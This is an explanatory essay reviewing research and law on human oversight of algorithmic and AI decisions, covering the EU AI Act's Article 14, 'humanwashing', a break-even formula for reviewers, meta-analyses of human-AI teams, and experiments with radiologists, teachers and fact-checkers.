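Green studied 41 laws, guidance documents and other official texts that set out a role for people in governments' use of algorithms. Twenty of them, mostly modelled on the GDPR, restrict "solely" automated decisions. Another 14 stress that officials must keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. None of those seven defines "meaningful" precisely, but together they suggest that overseers should be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works and avoid relying on it too much.

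According to Green, all these policies assume that people can oversee algorithms effectively, but they rarely cite evidence for this. Official guidance that does discuss the research usually expresses doubts. Green reads the research as showing that people can't reliably do what the policies require. He also sees a basic difficulty in asking officials to judge the quality of an algorithm's predictions when governments adopt algorithms because they expect them to predict better than those same officials.

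He also concludes from this that oversight policies can make things worse by giving flawed algorithms undeserved legitimacy. One of his main examples is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 Wisconsin Supreme Court decision about COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The court was worried about errors and bias in COMPAS, but it allowed judges to consider the scores in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion and the scores came with a list of concerns about the tool. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without COMPAS.

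Green finds this reasoning circular. Scores can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so there is no point in using a score if the judge would have chosen the same sentence without it. This argument is slightly too simple, because a score could change a judge's decision in some cases without determining the sentence on its own. But his main objection holds. The court was concerned that COMPAS might be inaccurate or unfair, and telling judges to use their discretion did nothing to make it more accurate or fairer.

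Officials can also promote an algorithm as better than people, then defend it by saying that people check it. Austria's public employment service uses an algorithm to help decide what support to offer job seekers. The service has promoted the algorithm as objective and precise, but when the public raised concerns, it described it as a mere "second opinion" that a human would review.

Allegheny County in Pennsylvania made a similar defence of a tool that helps child welfare staff decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. The county expected "few, if any, unintended adverse effects" because staff would use their own discretion. A later evaluation gave this claim some support, finding that staff had overridden many of the tool's errors. Green mentions this result but thinks most of the evidence is against such claims. Still, human oversight can work in some places, so a government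 would need to test it in each one. Green would require agencies to provide such evidence before they adopt an algorithm.

His claim about legitimacy is harder to test than his claim about people's abilities. In the examples, officials use human oversight to defend their algorithms, but we can't tell what they would have done without that defence. Wisconsin might have banned COMPAS from sentencing, or allowed it with some other justification.

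### The MABA-MABA trap

Engineers have long listed what "men are better at" and what "machines are better at", or MABA-MABA for short. People are flexible and understand context, for example, while machines are fast and consistent. Crootof and colleagues describe a trap that policymakers can fall into when they rely on such lists. A policymaker notices that an algorithm is bad at something humans are supposed to be good at, and adds a human to compensate.

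Crootof and colleagues warn that a system combining people and machines can end up with "the worst of both worlds", because each affects the other's work. A hospital might add doctors to DocBot because they understand the patient's circumstances, but if DocBot produces plans faster than the doctors can read them, they won't have time to use that understanding. If the doctors do take the time, the hospital loses DocBot's speed.

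They illustrate this with the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. After a mechanical failure, the instruments showed that a valve was closed when it was open, and the plant had no instrument to show whether water still covered the reactor core. The staff took actions that uncovered the core, which would look like human error without that context. People may be better than machines at handling an unexpected emergency, but these operators had to handle one with false information from the machine.

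Crootof and colleagues agree that regulators should look at the whole system, including the interface, the training and the organisation around it. They don't argue that humans should stay out, and they disagree among themselves about how good humans and algorithms are at making decisions.

In *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, also lists the MABA-MABA trap among several mistaken assumptions about human oversight. It gives a real case for each.

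| Mistaken assumption | Example |
|---|---|
| The system will only meet the conditions it was designed for | In 2016, a Tesla on autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky, and the crash was fatal |
| The system will hand over unusual cases to a person | Babylon Health's symptom checker, part of a British health service, missed serious conditions such as heart attacks |
| Automation does not influence human judgement | Radiologists reading mammograms became less accurate when an AI made wrong suggestions |
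| A decision is not automated if a human supervises it | Police in Durham, England, often followed an algorithm's predictions of reoffending, although officers had the final say |
| The human has the authority to decide | Advisers to the UK exams regulator had no power to change how it applied its 2020 grading algorithm |
| Humans and machines work better together | Boeing expected pilots to deal with the situations that MCAS could not |

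These cases show that each assumption can fail, but not how often it does. The exam case fits less well than some others because the advisers weren't operators checking individual grades. The Durham officers may have been right to follow the algorithm if it predicted reoffending better than they could, but it would be a mistake to describe the result as independent human judgement.

### Humanwashing

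Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) say in *Humanwashing* that people use the phrase "human in the loop" to make AI systems sound safe without explaining what the human does. They compare this to greenwashing, in which companies exaggerate how environmentally friendly their products are.

Wilson and colleagues blame the "loop" metaphor for part of the confusion. If a colleague keeps you "in the loop", you receive information but probably don't have to do anything. In a robot's control loop, sensors send information to a controller, which sends commands back to the motors, so a person in that loop can steer the robot. They argue that most decision systems have no such loop. A bank's software takes in data from many sources and produces an answer, which doesn't normally flow back to those sources. A bank that describes its employee as "in the loop" may therefore suggest that she steers the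 process when she only sees the result.

The law can encourage this vagueness. Wilson and colleagues point out that the EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, since withdrawn, excluded systems in which a human played a role. This gave companies a reason to say their systems had a human in the loop without giving further details.

Wilson and colleagues suggest asking what effect the human is supposed to have and whether anyone has evidence of it. If the human has no evident effect on the decisions, they consider the label likely to be humanwashing. These questions are useful for buyers and journalists, but a company without evidence may simply not have measured the effect. The paper doesn't examine particular companies' claims, so it doesn't show how common humanwashing is.

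### Does the law ask for more than presence?

Regulators can reply that the law already requires effective human oversight, so a company with a token reviewer is breaking it. The EU's AI Act is the best test of this reply. Its Article 14 covers "high-risk" AI systems, which include many used in education, employment and asylum decisions.

*Article 14*, whose current text is on the European Commission's website, requires providers, the companies that develop the systems, to design systems that people can "effectively" oversee. The oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice when something goes wrong, interpret the output correctly, override it, and bring the system to a safe stop. They must also be able to "remain aware"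 of automation bias, which the article names.

For certain biometric identification systems, Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. However, EU or national law can waive this requirement in policing, migration, border control and asylum if it would be disproportionate.

These duties do not apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them in July 2026 but left the wording of Article 14 unchanged. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to sensitive uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already come under EU safety law.

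The text partly supports the regulators' reply. An overseer who doesn't understand the system, or has no power to override it, would not satisfy Article 14. Article 26(2) also requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Crootof and colleagues had criticised a 2021 draft for mentioning competence, training and authority only in its preamble, so the final law is stronger in this respect.

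Article 14 is weaker on over-reliance. Laux and Ruschemeier believe that it is the first rule in EU law to name a cognitive bias, but it only requires awareness of the bias, not a reduction in it. A provider might therefore think that a warning in the user manual is enough, but they argue that a warning with no effect can't satisfy the article, because it requires effective oversight.

The duty also falls, at best, on only one of the right parties. Article 14 makes the provider responsible for awareness of automation bias, but many of its causes, such as tiredness and a heavy workload, depend on the deployer. If a hospital gives its doctors too many plans to check, the company that built DocBot can do little about it. Laux and Ruschemeier think Article 26(2) can be read as extending the duty to deployers, though it doesn't mention automation bias.

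Enforcement would be difficult even if everyone accepted these readings. A regulator would have to show that an overseer had relied on the AI too much, and a single bad decision rarely proves this, because people also make mistakes for other reasons. Rerunning the process as an experiment would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier think the most practical option is to have expert witnesses examine the overseers' working conditions. The witnesses could check timestamps, for example, to see whether someone approved decisions too quickly to have read them.

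Sometimes nobody can say what the right decision would have been. Laux and Ruschemeier imagine an AI that selects candidates for job interviews. Its provider defines fairness as inviting women at a rate at least 80% of the rate for men. If the AI picks three of ten women and four of ten men, the women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the selection fails the provider's test. But the employer's overseer may still judge it fair, and EU discrimination law doesn't bind her to the provider's percentage. If she approves the selection, a court can't easily tell whether she trusted the AI too much or disagreed with the test.

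A strong focus on automation bias may also do harm. A cautious provider could design a system that makes overseers doubt correct outputs, and the people affected would suffer from the resulting mistakes. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that lawmakers may have accepted some additional human error to keep humans making the decisions. If so, lawmakers made a choice about values, which is separate from the claim that oversight reduces risk.

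A promise of human review can help exempt a system from Article 14, whose rules are supposed to make such review effective. Under Article 6(3), a system in a sensitive area doesn't count as high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm and meets one of several conditions. One condition concerns systems that aren't meant to replace or influence an earlier human assessment "without proper human review". Laux and Ruschemeier object that the provider makes this judgement itself before selling the system, and that the Act sets no standard for the reviewer.

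Article 14 also gives little detail on how to involve the overseer. Chiodo and colleagues criticise it and Article 22 of the GDPR as simplistic about humans in the loop. A system that gives the overseer a single answer to accept or reject could apparently comply just as well as one that consults the overseer throughout.

The regulators are therefore right that Article 14 requires more than a person's presence. But most of its specific requirements concern what overseers know and can do, and it doesn't require anyone to measure whether their involvement improves the results. The EDPS sets a higher standard by defining effective oversight as involvement with "a tangible, positive impact on outcomes", though it says it isn't interpreting the law. A hospital could train its doctors, warn them about automation bias and let them override any plan without counting how many of DocBot's errors they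 correct or how many good plans they spoil.

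## Does adding a human improve a machine's decisions?

If a hospital counted the errors its doctors correct and the good plans they spoil, it could work out with simple arithmetic whether the doctors make DocBot more accurate. The same arithmetic works for any machine whose outputs a person can change.

### The break-even point

Suppose a machine is right with probability *a*, and a person with catch rate *c* and harmful override rate *s* reviews every output. Wrong outputs make up 1 − *a* of all cases. The reviewer fixes a share *c* of them, which adds (1 − *a*) × *c* to the accuracy. Right outputs make up *a* of all cases, and the reviewer spoils a share *s* of them, which takes away *a* × *s*. The accuracy therefore changes by

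(1 − *a*) × *c* − *a* × *s*

Review helps only if this is above zero, which means that

*c* / *s* > *a* / (1 − *a*)

The right-hand side is the odds that the machine is right. If the machine is right nine times out of ten, the odds are 9 to 1, so the reviewer's catch rate has to be more than nine times their harmful override rate to improve the decisions.

If a machine gets 900 of 1,000 cases right, a reviewer who catches 40% of its errors and spoils 5% of its right outputs will fix 40 cases and spoil 45. Accuracy falls from 90% to 89.5%. This reviewer isn't obviously careless, but their catch rate is only eight times their harmful override rate. It would have to be more than nine times that rate to improve accuracy, because the machine is right nine times as often as it is wrong.

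The table shows what the same reviewer would do to better and worse machines.

| Machine's accuracy | Ratio of *c* to *s* needed to break even | Accuracy after this review |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.3 | 78.5% |
| 80% | 4 | 84% |
| 90% | 9 | 89.5% |
| 99% | 99 | 94.5% |

A reviewer who raises a mediocre machine's accuracy by four points lowers an excellent machine's accuracy by more than four. If a machine is 99% accurate, even a reviewer who corrects every error will reduce overall accuracy by spoiling more than about one in a hundred of its correct outputs.

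In a yes-or-no decision, every change a reviewer makes either fixes an error or creates one, so the review improves accuracy if more than half of the changes are right. The reviewer in the example changed 85 outputs, and 40 of those changes (47%) were right. If there are more than two options, a reviewer can also replace one wrong answer with another, which doesn't affect accuracy.

A reviewer who is less accurate than the machine can still improve its decisions, but only if she limits her changes to cases where she is more likely to be right than it is. Suppose a doctor is right in 80% of cases, whether or not DocBot is right about them, and always replaces DocBot's diagnosis with her own. Her catch rate is then 80% and her harmful override rate is 20%, a ratio of 4, and accuracy falls from DocBot's 90% to her own 80%.

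Even a selective reviewer can help only to the extent that people and the machine fail on different cases. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues gave the same questions to online participants and to GPT-5-mini, a small language model from 2025. The questions covered general knowledge, long documents and spotting deception, among other things. The AI alone got 68.9% right. People were right where the AI was wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, so a reviewer who fixed all of those errors and introduced none would have reached about 78%. The best method they found for choosing between the human and AI answers reached only 69.3%, because the AI was often just as confident when it was wrong.

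*c* and *s* are fixed in the formula, but they may change when the machine does. An improved DocBot may make only mistakes that doctors also find hard to spot, and doctors who rarely see mistakes may stop looking for them. A hospital that had measured both rates would have to measure them again after an upgrade.

### When some errors cost more than others

Accuracy counts every error equally, but a doctor may rightly care more about missing a cancer than about ordering an unnecessary scan. Let *F* be the average cost of an error that the reviewer fixes, *N* the average cost of a new error that the reviewer introduces, and *k* the cost of reviewing one case. The review is then worthwhile if

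(1 − *a*) × *c* × *F* − *a* × *s* × *N* > *k*

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) provides realistic figures from an experiment with radiologists. Judging by their recommendations, the typical radiologist treated a false alarm as half as bad as a missed disease. The researchers paid about $10 for each patient's X-ray reading.

If a missed disease is twice as bad as a false alarm, the review in the example with 1,000 cases could help patients even though it lowers accuracy to 89.5%. If all 40 errors the reviewer fixed were missed diseases and all 45 new errors were false alarms, the new errors would be as bad as 22.5 missed diseases, so the review would prevent the equivalent of 17.5 missed diseases. If the reviewer instead removed 40 false alarms and introduced 45 missed diseases, accuracy would be the same, but patients would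 be worse off by the equivalent of 25 missed diseases.

The 1,000 reviews would cost $10,000, so even the helpful reviewer would be worth paying only if preventing a missed disease were worth more than about $570. For a serious illness it clearly is, but many automated decisions have much smaller stakes, such as whether to flag a $30 payment.

### Helping people and helping machines

Suppose doctors are 80% accurate on their own and 86% accurate with DocBot, while DocBot alone is 90% accurate. The company that sells DocBot can truthfully advertise that it makes doctors six points more accurate, but the doctors' decisions with DocBot are still four points less accurate than DocBot's alone.

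Testing whether AI helps people requires a different comparison from testing whether people help AI. For the first, researchers compare people who have the AI with people who don't. If the people with the AI do better, that is called augmentation. For the second, they compare people who have the AI with the AI working alone. If the combination beats both the human alone and the AI alone, it has synergy.

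The right comparison depends on what the hospital would otherwise do. If doctors now do all the diagnosing and the law requires them to continue, the hospital only needs to know whether DocBot helps them. If the hospital could run DocBot by itself and is thinking of adding doctors, it needs to know whether doctors and DocBot together do better than DocBot alone. Evidence that doctors with AI outperform doctors without it doesn't show that adding a doctor makes the AI safer, because it doesn't include a comparison with the AI alone.

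*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) studies reviewers who check whether a claim meets a list of legal requirements before a court issues a default judgment, which is a ruling against someone who hasn't responded to a lawsuit. An AI assistant raised the reviewers' accuracy by 5.3 percentage points and cut the time they spent on each requirement by more than a quarter. This is a good reason for a court to give its reviewers the assistant. To learn what the reviewers add to the assistant, the court would have to compare the assisted reviewers' results with the assistant's own.

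Xu and colleagues made both comparisons on the questions their AI was least confident about. People got 28.4% of these right unaided. When they could see the AI's two most likely answers with short explanations, they got 38.3% right, compared with 37.7% for the AI alone. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions where the AI's suggestions were right and by 5.3 points where they were wrong, though the smaller gain was not statistically significant. Most of the improvement therefore came from people accepting good suggestions, and there is little sign that they corrected bad ones.

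### Hundreds of experiments together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 that each measured the performance of humans alone, AI alone and the two together. The experiments produced 370 effect sizes because many tested several versions of a task or measured performance in several ways.

The experiments used different measures, such as accuracy, speed and quality, so Vaccaro and colleagues combined them by converting each result into Hedges' *g*. This is the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, a measure of how much people's scores vary. It includes a small correction because the raw figure tends to be too high in small samples. If participants' accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a *g* of −0.23 means that the combination was 2.3 points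 less accurate. By convention, a *g* of about 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. These labels don't show how much an effect matters in practice, because a tiny improvement can produce a large *g* if everyone scores almost the same.

In the experiments, people working with AI did better on average than people alone (*g* = 0.64), an effect called augmentation. There was no synergy, because the combination did worse on average than whichever of the two, person or AI, was better alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

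The estimate of −0.23 compares the combination with the better of the human and the AI, which is sometimes the human, so it doesn't directly show the effect of adding a human to a machine. Vaccaro and colleagues compare the combination with the AI alone in their supplement. Across all the experiments, the combination did slightly better than the AI (*g* = 0.30), but the confidence interval runs from −0.03 to 0.62, so the true average could be zero. This average also combines two opposite results.

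| Human and AI together, compared with | All results | AI stronger alone | Human stronger alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.40 |
| AI alone | 0.30 | −0.53 | 2.20 |
| Better of the two | −0.23 | −0.54 | 0.46 |

In the 249 results where the AI was stronger alone, adding a human made its performance clearly worse. In the 121 where the human was stronger, the combination did much better than the AI alone. Replacing the AI with the human would have achieved part of that gain, but the combination also outperformed the human alone. An organisation considering a human reviewer should therefore first find out whether the human or the AI does better alone. It should also test the combination, because these results are averages.

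Vaccaro and colleagues discuss an experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) that shows both patterns with the same interface and the same pool of participants. People had to spot fake hotel reviews in one task and identify birds in another, and the AI alone was 73% accurate at both. For the hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate alone and 69% accurate with the AI's help, still below the AI alone. For the birds, people were 81% accurate alone and 90% accurate with the AI's help.

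The AI was equally accurate at both tasks, so the break-even ratio was 2.7 for both. People fell short of it for the hotel reviews and exceeded it for the birds. Accuracy on the birds rose from 73% to 90%, so people must have avoided at least 63% of the AI's errors, even if they never got wrong anything the AI had right. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are good at a task are also better at telling when to trust the AI, which would explain the pattern.

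The type of task also mattered. On decision tasks, in which people choose between fixed options or give a number, combinations did worse than the better of the human or the AI alone (*g* = −0.27). On creation tasks, such as writing a text, the estimate was positive (*g* = 0.19), but with only 34 results the true effect could be zero. The difference between the two types was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues think creation tasks may do better because they mix parts that need human knowledge or inspiration with routine parts that an AI can fill in. In most of the decision tasks, the human and the AI each made the whole decision, and then the human made the final choice. Only three of the experiments divided the work between them in advance, too few to show whether this helps.

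### The October 2026 update

These experiments mostly used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, such as chatbots and image generators. They used AI agents to find studies, decide which qualified and extract the numbers, and designed the system to add new studies as they appear. The October 2026 version covers 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis.

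The overall pattern was the same. People with generative AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53, from 1,955 effect sizes) but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (*g* = −0.35, from the 171 effect sizes where the experiment had also tested the AI alone). In the earlier analysis, estimates for this second comparison rose from −0.56 for studies published in 2020 to 0.11 for 2023, which gave some hope of progress. The new figure doesn't continue that trend, although the two analyses cover different kinds of AI and aren't strictly comparable.

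The update lists the comparison with the AI alone as a secondary outcome but gives no estimate for it. We therefore can't tell from the average of −0.35 how often generative AI would have done better without a person.

It does add some evidence on what makes human-AI combinations work. People gained more from the AI when it was better than they were. Experiments that divided the labour, for example by giving the human and the AI different subtasks, had better results, whether the combination was compared with the human alone or with the better of the two. Explanations from the AI were associated with larger gains over people alone, whereas the 2024 analysis found no clear effect of explanations.

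Vaccaro and colleagues call these findings exploratory. They tested each factor separately, although the factors overlap, and didn't adjust for the number of tests. If researchers who divide the labour between human and machine also tend to choose tasks that suit teamwork, for example, the tasks could explain their better results. Settling this would require an experiment that varies only the division of labour.

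The averages themselves also need care:

- The results vary a great deal. In the update, about 94% of the variation in the comparison with the better of the two reflects real differences between studies and not chance. A hospital can't assume that its own result will be near the average.
- Few experiments tested the AI alone. The update's estimate of −0.35 comes from 54 experiments out of 451, and these may differ from the rest. When Vaccaro and colleagues left out eight of them with unusual results, the estimate shrank to −0.20, which was still a clear loss.
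- The AI agents may have missed studies or misread them. A second AI from another developer checked 30 papers at each stage. It agreed with 90% of the decisions about which abstracts to keep and found no wrong numbers among those it checked. The researchers' own checks were just as small.

The comparison is also slightly unfair to human-AI combinations. Researchers pick the better of the human and the AI after seeing the results, so the winner may have been partly lucky. An organisation that has to choose between them in advance will sometimes choose the worse one.

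Most experiments in the 2024 analysis measured only an overall score, which can hide the benefit of catching rare but terrible errors. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that this benefit may justify including people even if the AI is cheaper and more accurate on average. This is a good argument for including a reviewer who catches such errors, but someone would have to check that the reviewer does.

### Radiologists and a better machine

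Agarwal and colleagues studied how people use a machine's advice, which pooled results can't show. They recruited 227 professional radiologists, mostly through companies that provide remote X-ray readings to American hospitals. The radiologists read chest X-rays of past patients at Stanford's hospitals, estimated the probability of various problems, and said whether they would recommend treatment or further tests.

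The AI, CheXpert, estimated the probability of each problem from the X-ray alone. Its developers had trained it on 224,316 chest X-rays. The radiologists worked under four conditions: with only the X-ray, with the AI's probabilities added, with the patient's clinical history added, or with both added. The history included the treating doctor's notes and test results.

Each radiologist worked under all four conditions, so Agarwal and colleagues could compare the same person's readings across conditions. The largest group read different patients in each condition. A second group read the same 60 patients in every condition, with at least two weeks between readings so that they would forget the AI's answers. A third group read 50 patients without the AI and then again with it.

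Many chest problems have no definitive test, so Agarwal and colleagues asked five experienced chest specialists to judge every case and measured accuracy as agreement with their average opinion. The main results concern two broad categories: cloudy areas in the lungs, and abnormalities of the heart and the central part of the chest.

The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, so most of them would have done better by copying its answers. When they saw the AI's probabilities, the gap between its estimates and theirs shrank by 18.3%, but on average their accuracy did not improve and they took about 4% longer. The clinical history did help, bringing their estimates 4% closer to the panel's, so the radiologists had useful information that the AI lacked.

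The average effect was roughly zero because gains and losses cancelled out. The AI made radiologists more accurate when it predicted a very low probability of a problem, and less accurate when its prediction was uncertain. More information should never hurt someone who uses it perfectly, so Agarwal and colleagues looked for mistakes that could explain the losses.

They started with the way an ideal reasoner would combine two pieces of evidence. Such a reasoner works with odds, and multiplies the odds from their own reading by the strength of whatever new evidence the AI provides. In logarithms, multiplying becomes adding, so the researchers could estimate how much weight the radiologists gave to each part:

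log(final odds) = *b* × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + *d* × log(odds from own reading)

For an ideal reasoner, *b* and *d* are both 1. For the radiologists, *b* was 0.26 and *d* was 0.88, so they gave the AI far too little weight compared with their own judgement. Agarwal and colleagues call this automation neglect, the opposite of automation bias.

The AI sometimes did harm because radiologists double-counted evidence, an error called "signal dependence neglect". The AI's assessment was based on the same X-ray the radiologist had read, so the radiologist had already taken much of its information into account. But radiologists updated their estimates as if the AI's assessment were independent of their own. Automation neglect can't explain the harm, because a radiologist who gives good advice too little weight still does better than one who ignores it.

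Here is an example with invented probabilities. Suppose 10% of patients have a certain lung problem. A radiologist notices a faint shadow on an X-ray and puts the chance at 30%. The AI also gives 30%, because of the same shadow. Its estimate adds no new information, so she should stay at 30%. If she mistakenly treated the two estimates as independent, combining them in the ideal way would give about 62%. With the weights that Agarwal and colleagues estimated, she gives the AI less weight than independent evidence deserves and ends up at about 40%, which is still too high.

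An AI can do the most damage in this way when its prediction is uncertain, because a probability of 30% looks like a warning when the problem is rare. The experiment's results fit this explanation. In about 22% of the readings, double counting would push a radiologist in the opposite direction from an ideal reasoner, and in these readings the AI did make radiologists' estimates worse. But Agarwal and colleagues did not register this part of the analysis in advance, and other models of how people think might also fit the results.

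The experiment tested whether AI helps radiologists, but its results also bear on whether radiologists help AI. When the AI put the chance of a problem below 20%, it did better alone than the radiologists did with its help. When it was unsure, the radiologists did better than the AI. Agarwal and colleagues also calculated how well an ideal combination of the AI's estimates and the radiologists' unaided ones would do. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the combination would score 0.88, compared with 0.85 for the AI alone. The radiologists had useful information to add, but they lost most of it when they combined the estimates themselves.

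CheXpert dates from 2019, and a newer system that could also read the clinical history might reduce the radiologists' advantage. The radiologists also saw only 50 examples of CheXpert's output beforehand, and someone who used it for years might learn when to trust it. Lack of effort is a less likely explanation, since a bonus for accuracy made no significant difference and the participants did about as well as the radiologists who had originally diagnosed the patients.

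Moehring, one of the researchers, describes a similar result with fact-checkers in *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings*, an interview with Krass (2025). The fact-checkers saw an AI's estimate of how likely a statement was to be true. When the AI was very confident, they did worse with its help than it would have done alone, and they sometimes overrode it even when it gave a probability of 95%. Their main mistake was overestimating how much they knew, whereas the radiologists judged their own readings about right but underestimated the AI.

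In both experiments, people worsened the AI's results most where it was confident, and the radiologists could help most where it was unsure. Someone who reviews every case handles both kinds of case. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a fact-checking AI was 87.7% accurate and people were 75.1% accurate, but using people's answers only for the cases where the AI was least confident raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

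## Why do human reviewers miss a machine's errors?

To catch one of DocBot's mistakes, a doctor has to read the plan closely and form her own view of the patient. She also needs to know something that DocBot got wrong or left out, be in practice at writing such plans herself, and have enough time. A hospital can have a doctor sign every plan even when none of these conditions is met.

Some of the conditions get harder to meet as the machine improves. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about people who supervise automated industrial processes. Engineers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate, and the operator keeps the rest, mostly watching the machine and taking over when it fails. These interventions are rare and difficult, and the operator no longer gets practice for them through everyday work.

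### Looking for rare errors

Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep watching effectively for more than about half an hour if almost nothing happened. A doctor reviewing DocBot's plans has more to do than someone watching a dial, but she is also looking for something rare. If DocBot becomes 99% accurate, she may read a hundred plans to find one mistake.

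Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the research on complacency, in which people monitor a machine less closely because they think it is reliable. Complacency appeared when people had several tasks at once. They focused on the manual tasks and neglected the automated one. They watched the machine more closely when it was obviously unreliable. A more reliable DocBot could therefore lead the same doctors to catch a smaller share of its errors.

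A doctor with twenty patients waiting has good reason to spend less time on plans that are nearly always right. Spending less time becomes a problem if the rare errors are serious enough to deserve more attention than she gives them, or if the hospital assumes she reads every plan with full care.

### Seeing the machine's answer first

People who see an answer before making up their own minds tend to stay close to it, an effect known as anchoring. The source of the answer can matter too. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, tested this by giving education experts identical student work with a deliberately wrong score. They told some experts that a person had given the score and others that an AI had, and they varied whether the score was too harsh or too lenient.

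The participants were 1,339 working teachers in Greece, according to the news site Silicon Canals. In the harsh version, the answer deserved eight points but came with a score of five. The teachers could see which parts of the answer were correct, so they had the information they needed to fix the score.

Goulas and his co-authors measured how far each teacher's revised mark was from the correct one. When the original score was too harsh, this gap was 22% larger if teachers thought the score came from an AI. When the original score was too lenient, thinking it came from an AI made no detectable difference.

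The experiment is good evidence that people can trust an AI's mistake more than the same mistake by a person, but much of what reviewers miss may have nothing to do with AI. Suppose teachers who believed a colleague had given the harsh score ended up one point away from the correct mark on average. Teachers who believed an AI had given it would then have been 1.22 points away. Only 0.22 points of that error would be due to believing the score came from an AI, and the rest would have occurred with a human's score too.

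The difference between harsh and lenient errors also shows that the teachers didn't simply defer to machines. They credited the AI with more ability and responsibility when it was harsh, and this accounted statistically for over half of the label's effect. Megalokonomou, a Monash researcher who worked on the study, says in the Monash Business School article *AI blind spot* that people read strictness as competence. This explanation is less certain than the effect, because the researchers could randomly assign the labels but not the teachers' opinions of the AI.

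### Checking compared with simply agreeing

A reviewer who wants to do better than this can question the machine or look things up. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, studied how well this works, using hard two-choice questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language few people know. Participants knew that an AI model was usually but not always right. It answered 75% of the questions correctly, so anyone who always agreed with it would have scored 75%.

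In the first study, 192 people answered four questions each, discussed them with the model, and could then change their answers. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have done significantly better by accepting the model's original answers.

The published figures allow a rough estimate of where they lost those four points. Each participant got one question on which the model's original answer was wrong, and they ended up right on 72 of these 192 questions, a catch rate of 37.5%. To reach 71% overall, they must have been wrong on about 18% of the questions the model had got right. Their catch rate was therefore about twice their harmful override rate, but with a machine that is 75% accurate, it had to be three times that rate to break even.

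Even a catch rate of 37.5% overstates the reviewers' skill at finding errors. In 20 of the 72 cases, the model gave the right answer during the conversation, so participants only had to follow it. In 40 cases, about one in five of the model's original errors, participants got the model to contradict itself or worked out the answer by questioning it in different ways.

Half of the participants had first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. They did better than the others on questions where the model was wrong, which suggests that seeing only one side makes errors harder to notice. However, this comparison was exploratory, and the arguments did not significantly improve accuracy overall.

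The second study gave people much more time. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers, who answered 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, they read an AI's answer and then did about 20 minutes of online research. Half of them also got a list of AI-written questions to guide their research. People with the list scored 73%, those without it scored 74%, and the AI alone again scored 75%. The research cost $17.50 per question and did not make the answers any more accurate than the AI's.

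After doing the research, participants were more confident in the AI's answers, even the wrong ones. This also happened in a later group who were paid an extra $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues blame confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence for what one already believes. For example, someone who confirms one claim in the AI's answer may trust the whole answer more, even if another claim is wrong.

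This is plausible, but the questions may also have been hard to research. If the web pages that are easiest to find support the wrong answer, an unbiased person who reads them will also become more confident in it. Another ten people researched the questions without seeing the AI's answers and scored 73% on average. Two of them beat all 106 people in the main study, while two others did worse than almost everyone. Ten people are too few to show that the AI's answers held good researchers back. Still, online research alone was about as accurate as the AI alone, and people gained almost nothing by having both.

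Both studies used models from 2023 and mostly non-expert participants, so they don't show how well a surgeon would check a current model's answers about surgery.

### Reviewers who know no more than the machine

A reviewer also needs information that can reveal the machine's mistake. The ETH students lacked it because they read the same profiles the algorithm used.

Recchia and colleagues found a similar limit when they reanalysed data from Bowman and colleagues (2022), whose results had been more encouraging. In that experiment, people who could talk to an AI model did better than either people or the model alone. On general knowledge questions, they may have succeeded partly by answering for themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise accepting the model's. People who went beyond a single exchange with the model were less likely to be right. They may have talked for longer because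 their questions were harder, but there is little sign that the extra discussion helped them find errors.

If people helped mainly by knowing things that the model didn't, they will help less as models learn more. Bainbridge had argued more generally that if a computer makes the decisions because human judgement isn't good enough, the operator who must judge which ones to accept has "an impossible task". A computer can also weigh more factors, and weigh them faster, than a person can follow. The operator can then judge only whether a decision looks acceptable, and a wrong decision may look acceptable too.

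An answer can be easier to check than to produce, so "impossible" is too strong for many kinds of review. A doctor who is worse than DocBot at choosing between thirty drugs can still notice that it has chosen one the patient is allergic to. She is most likely to catch this error if she has the patient's allergy record and DocBot doesn't.

### Losing practice

Skills fade when people don't use them. Bainbridge warned that a formerly experienced operator who has spent years monitoring a machine may now be inexperienced. People also remember how a process works by working with it regularly and seeing what their actions do, so classroom lessons are a poor substitute. The first people to supervise an automated system usually have skills from doing the work by hand, but later supervisors may never have learned them.

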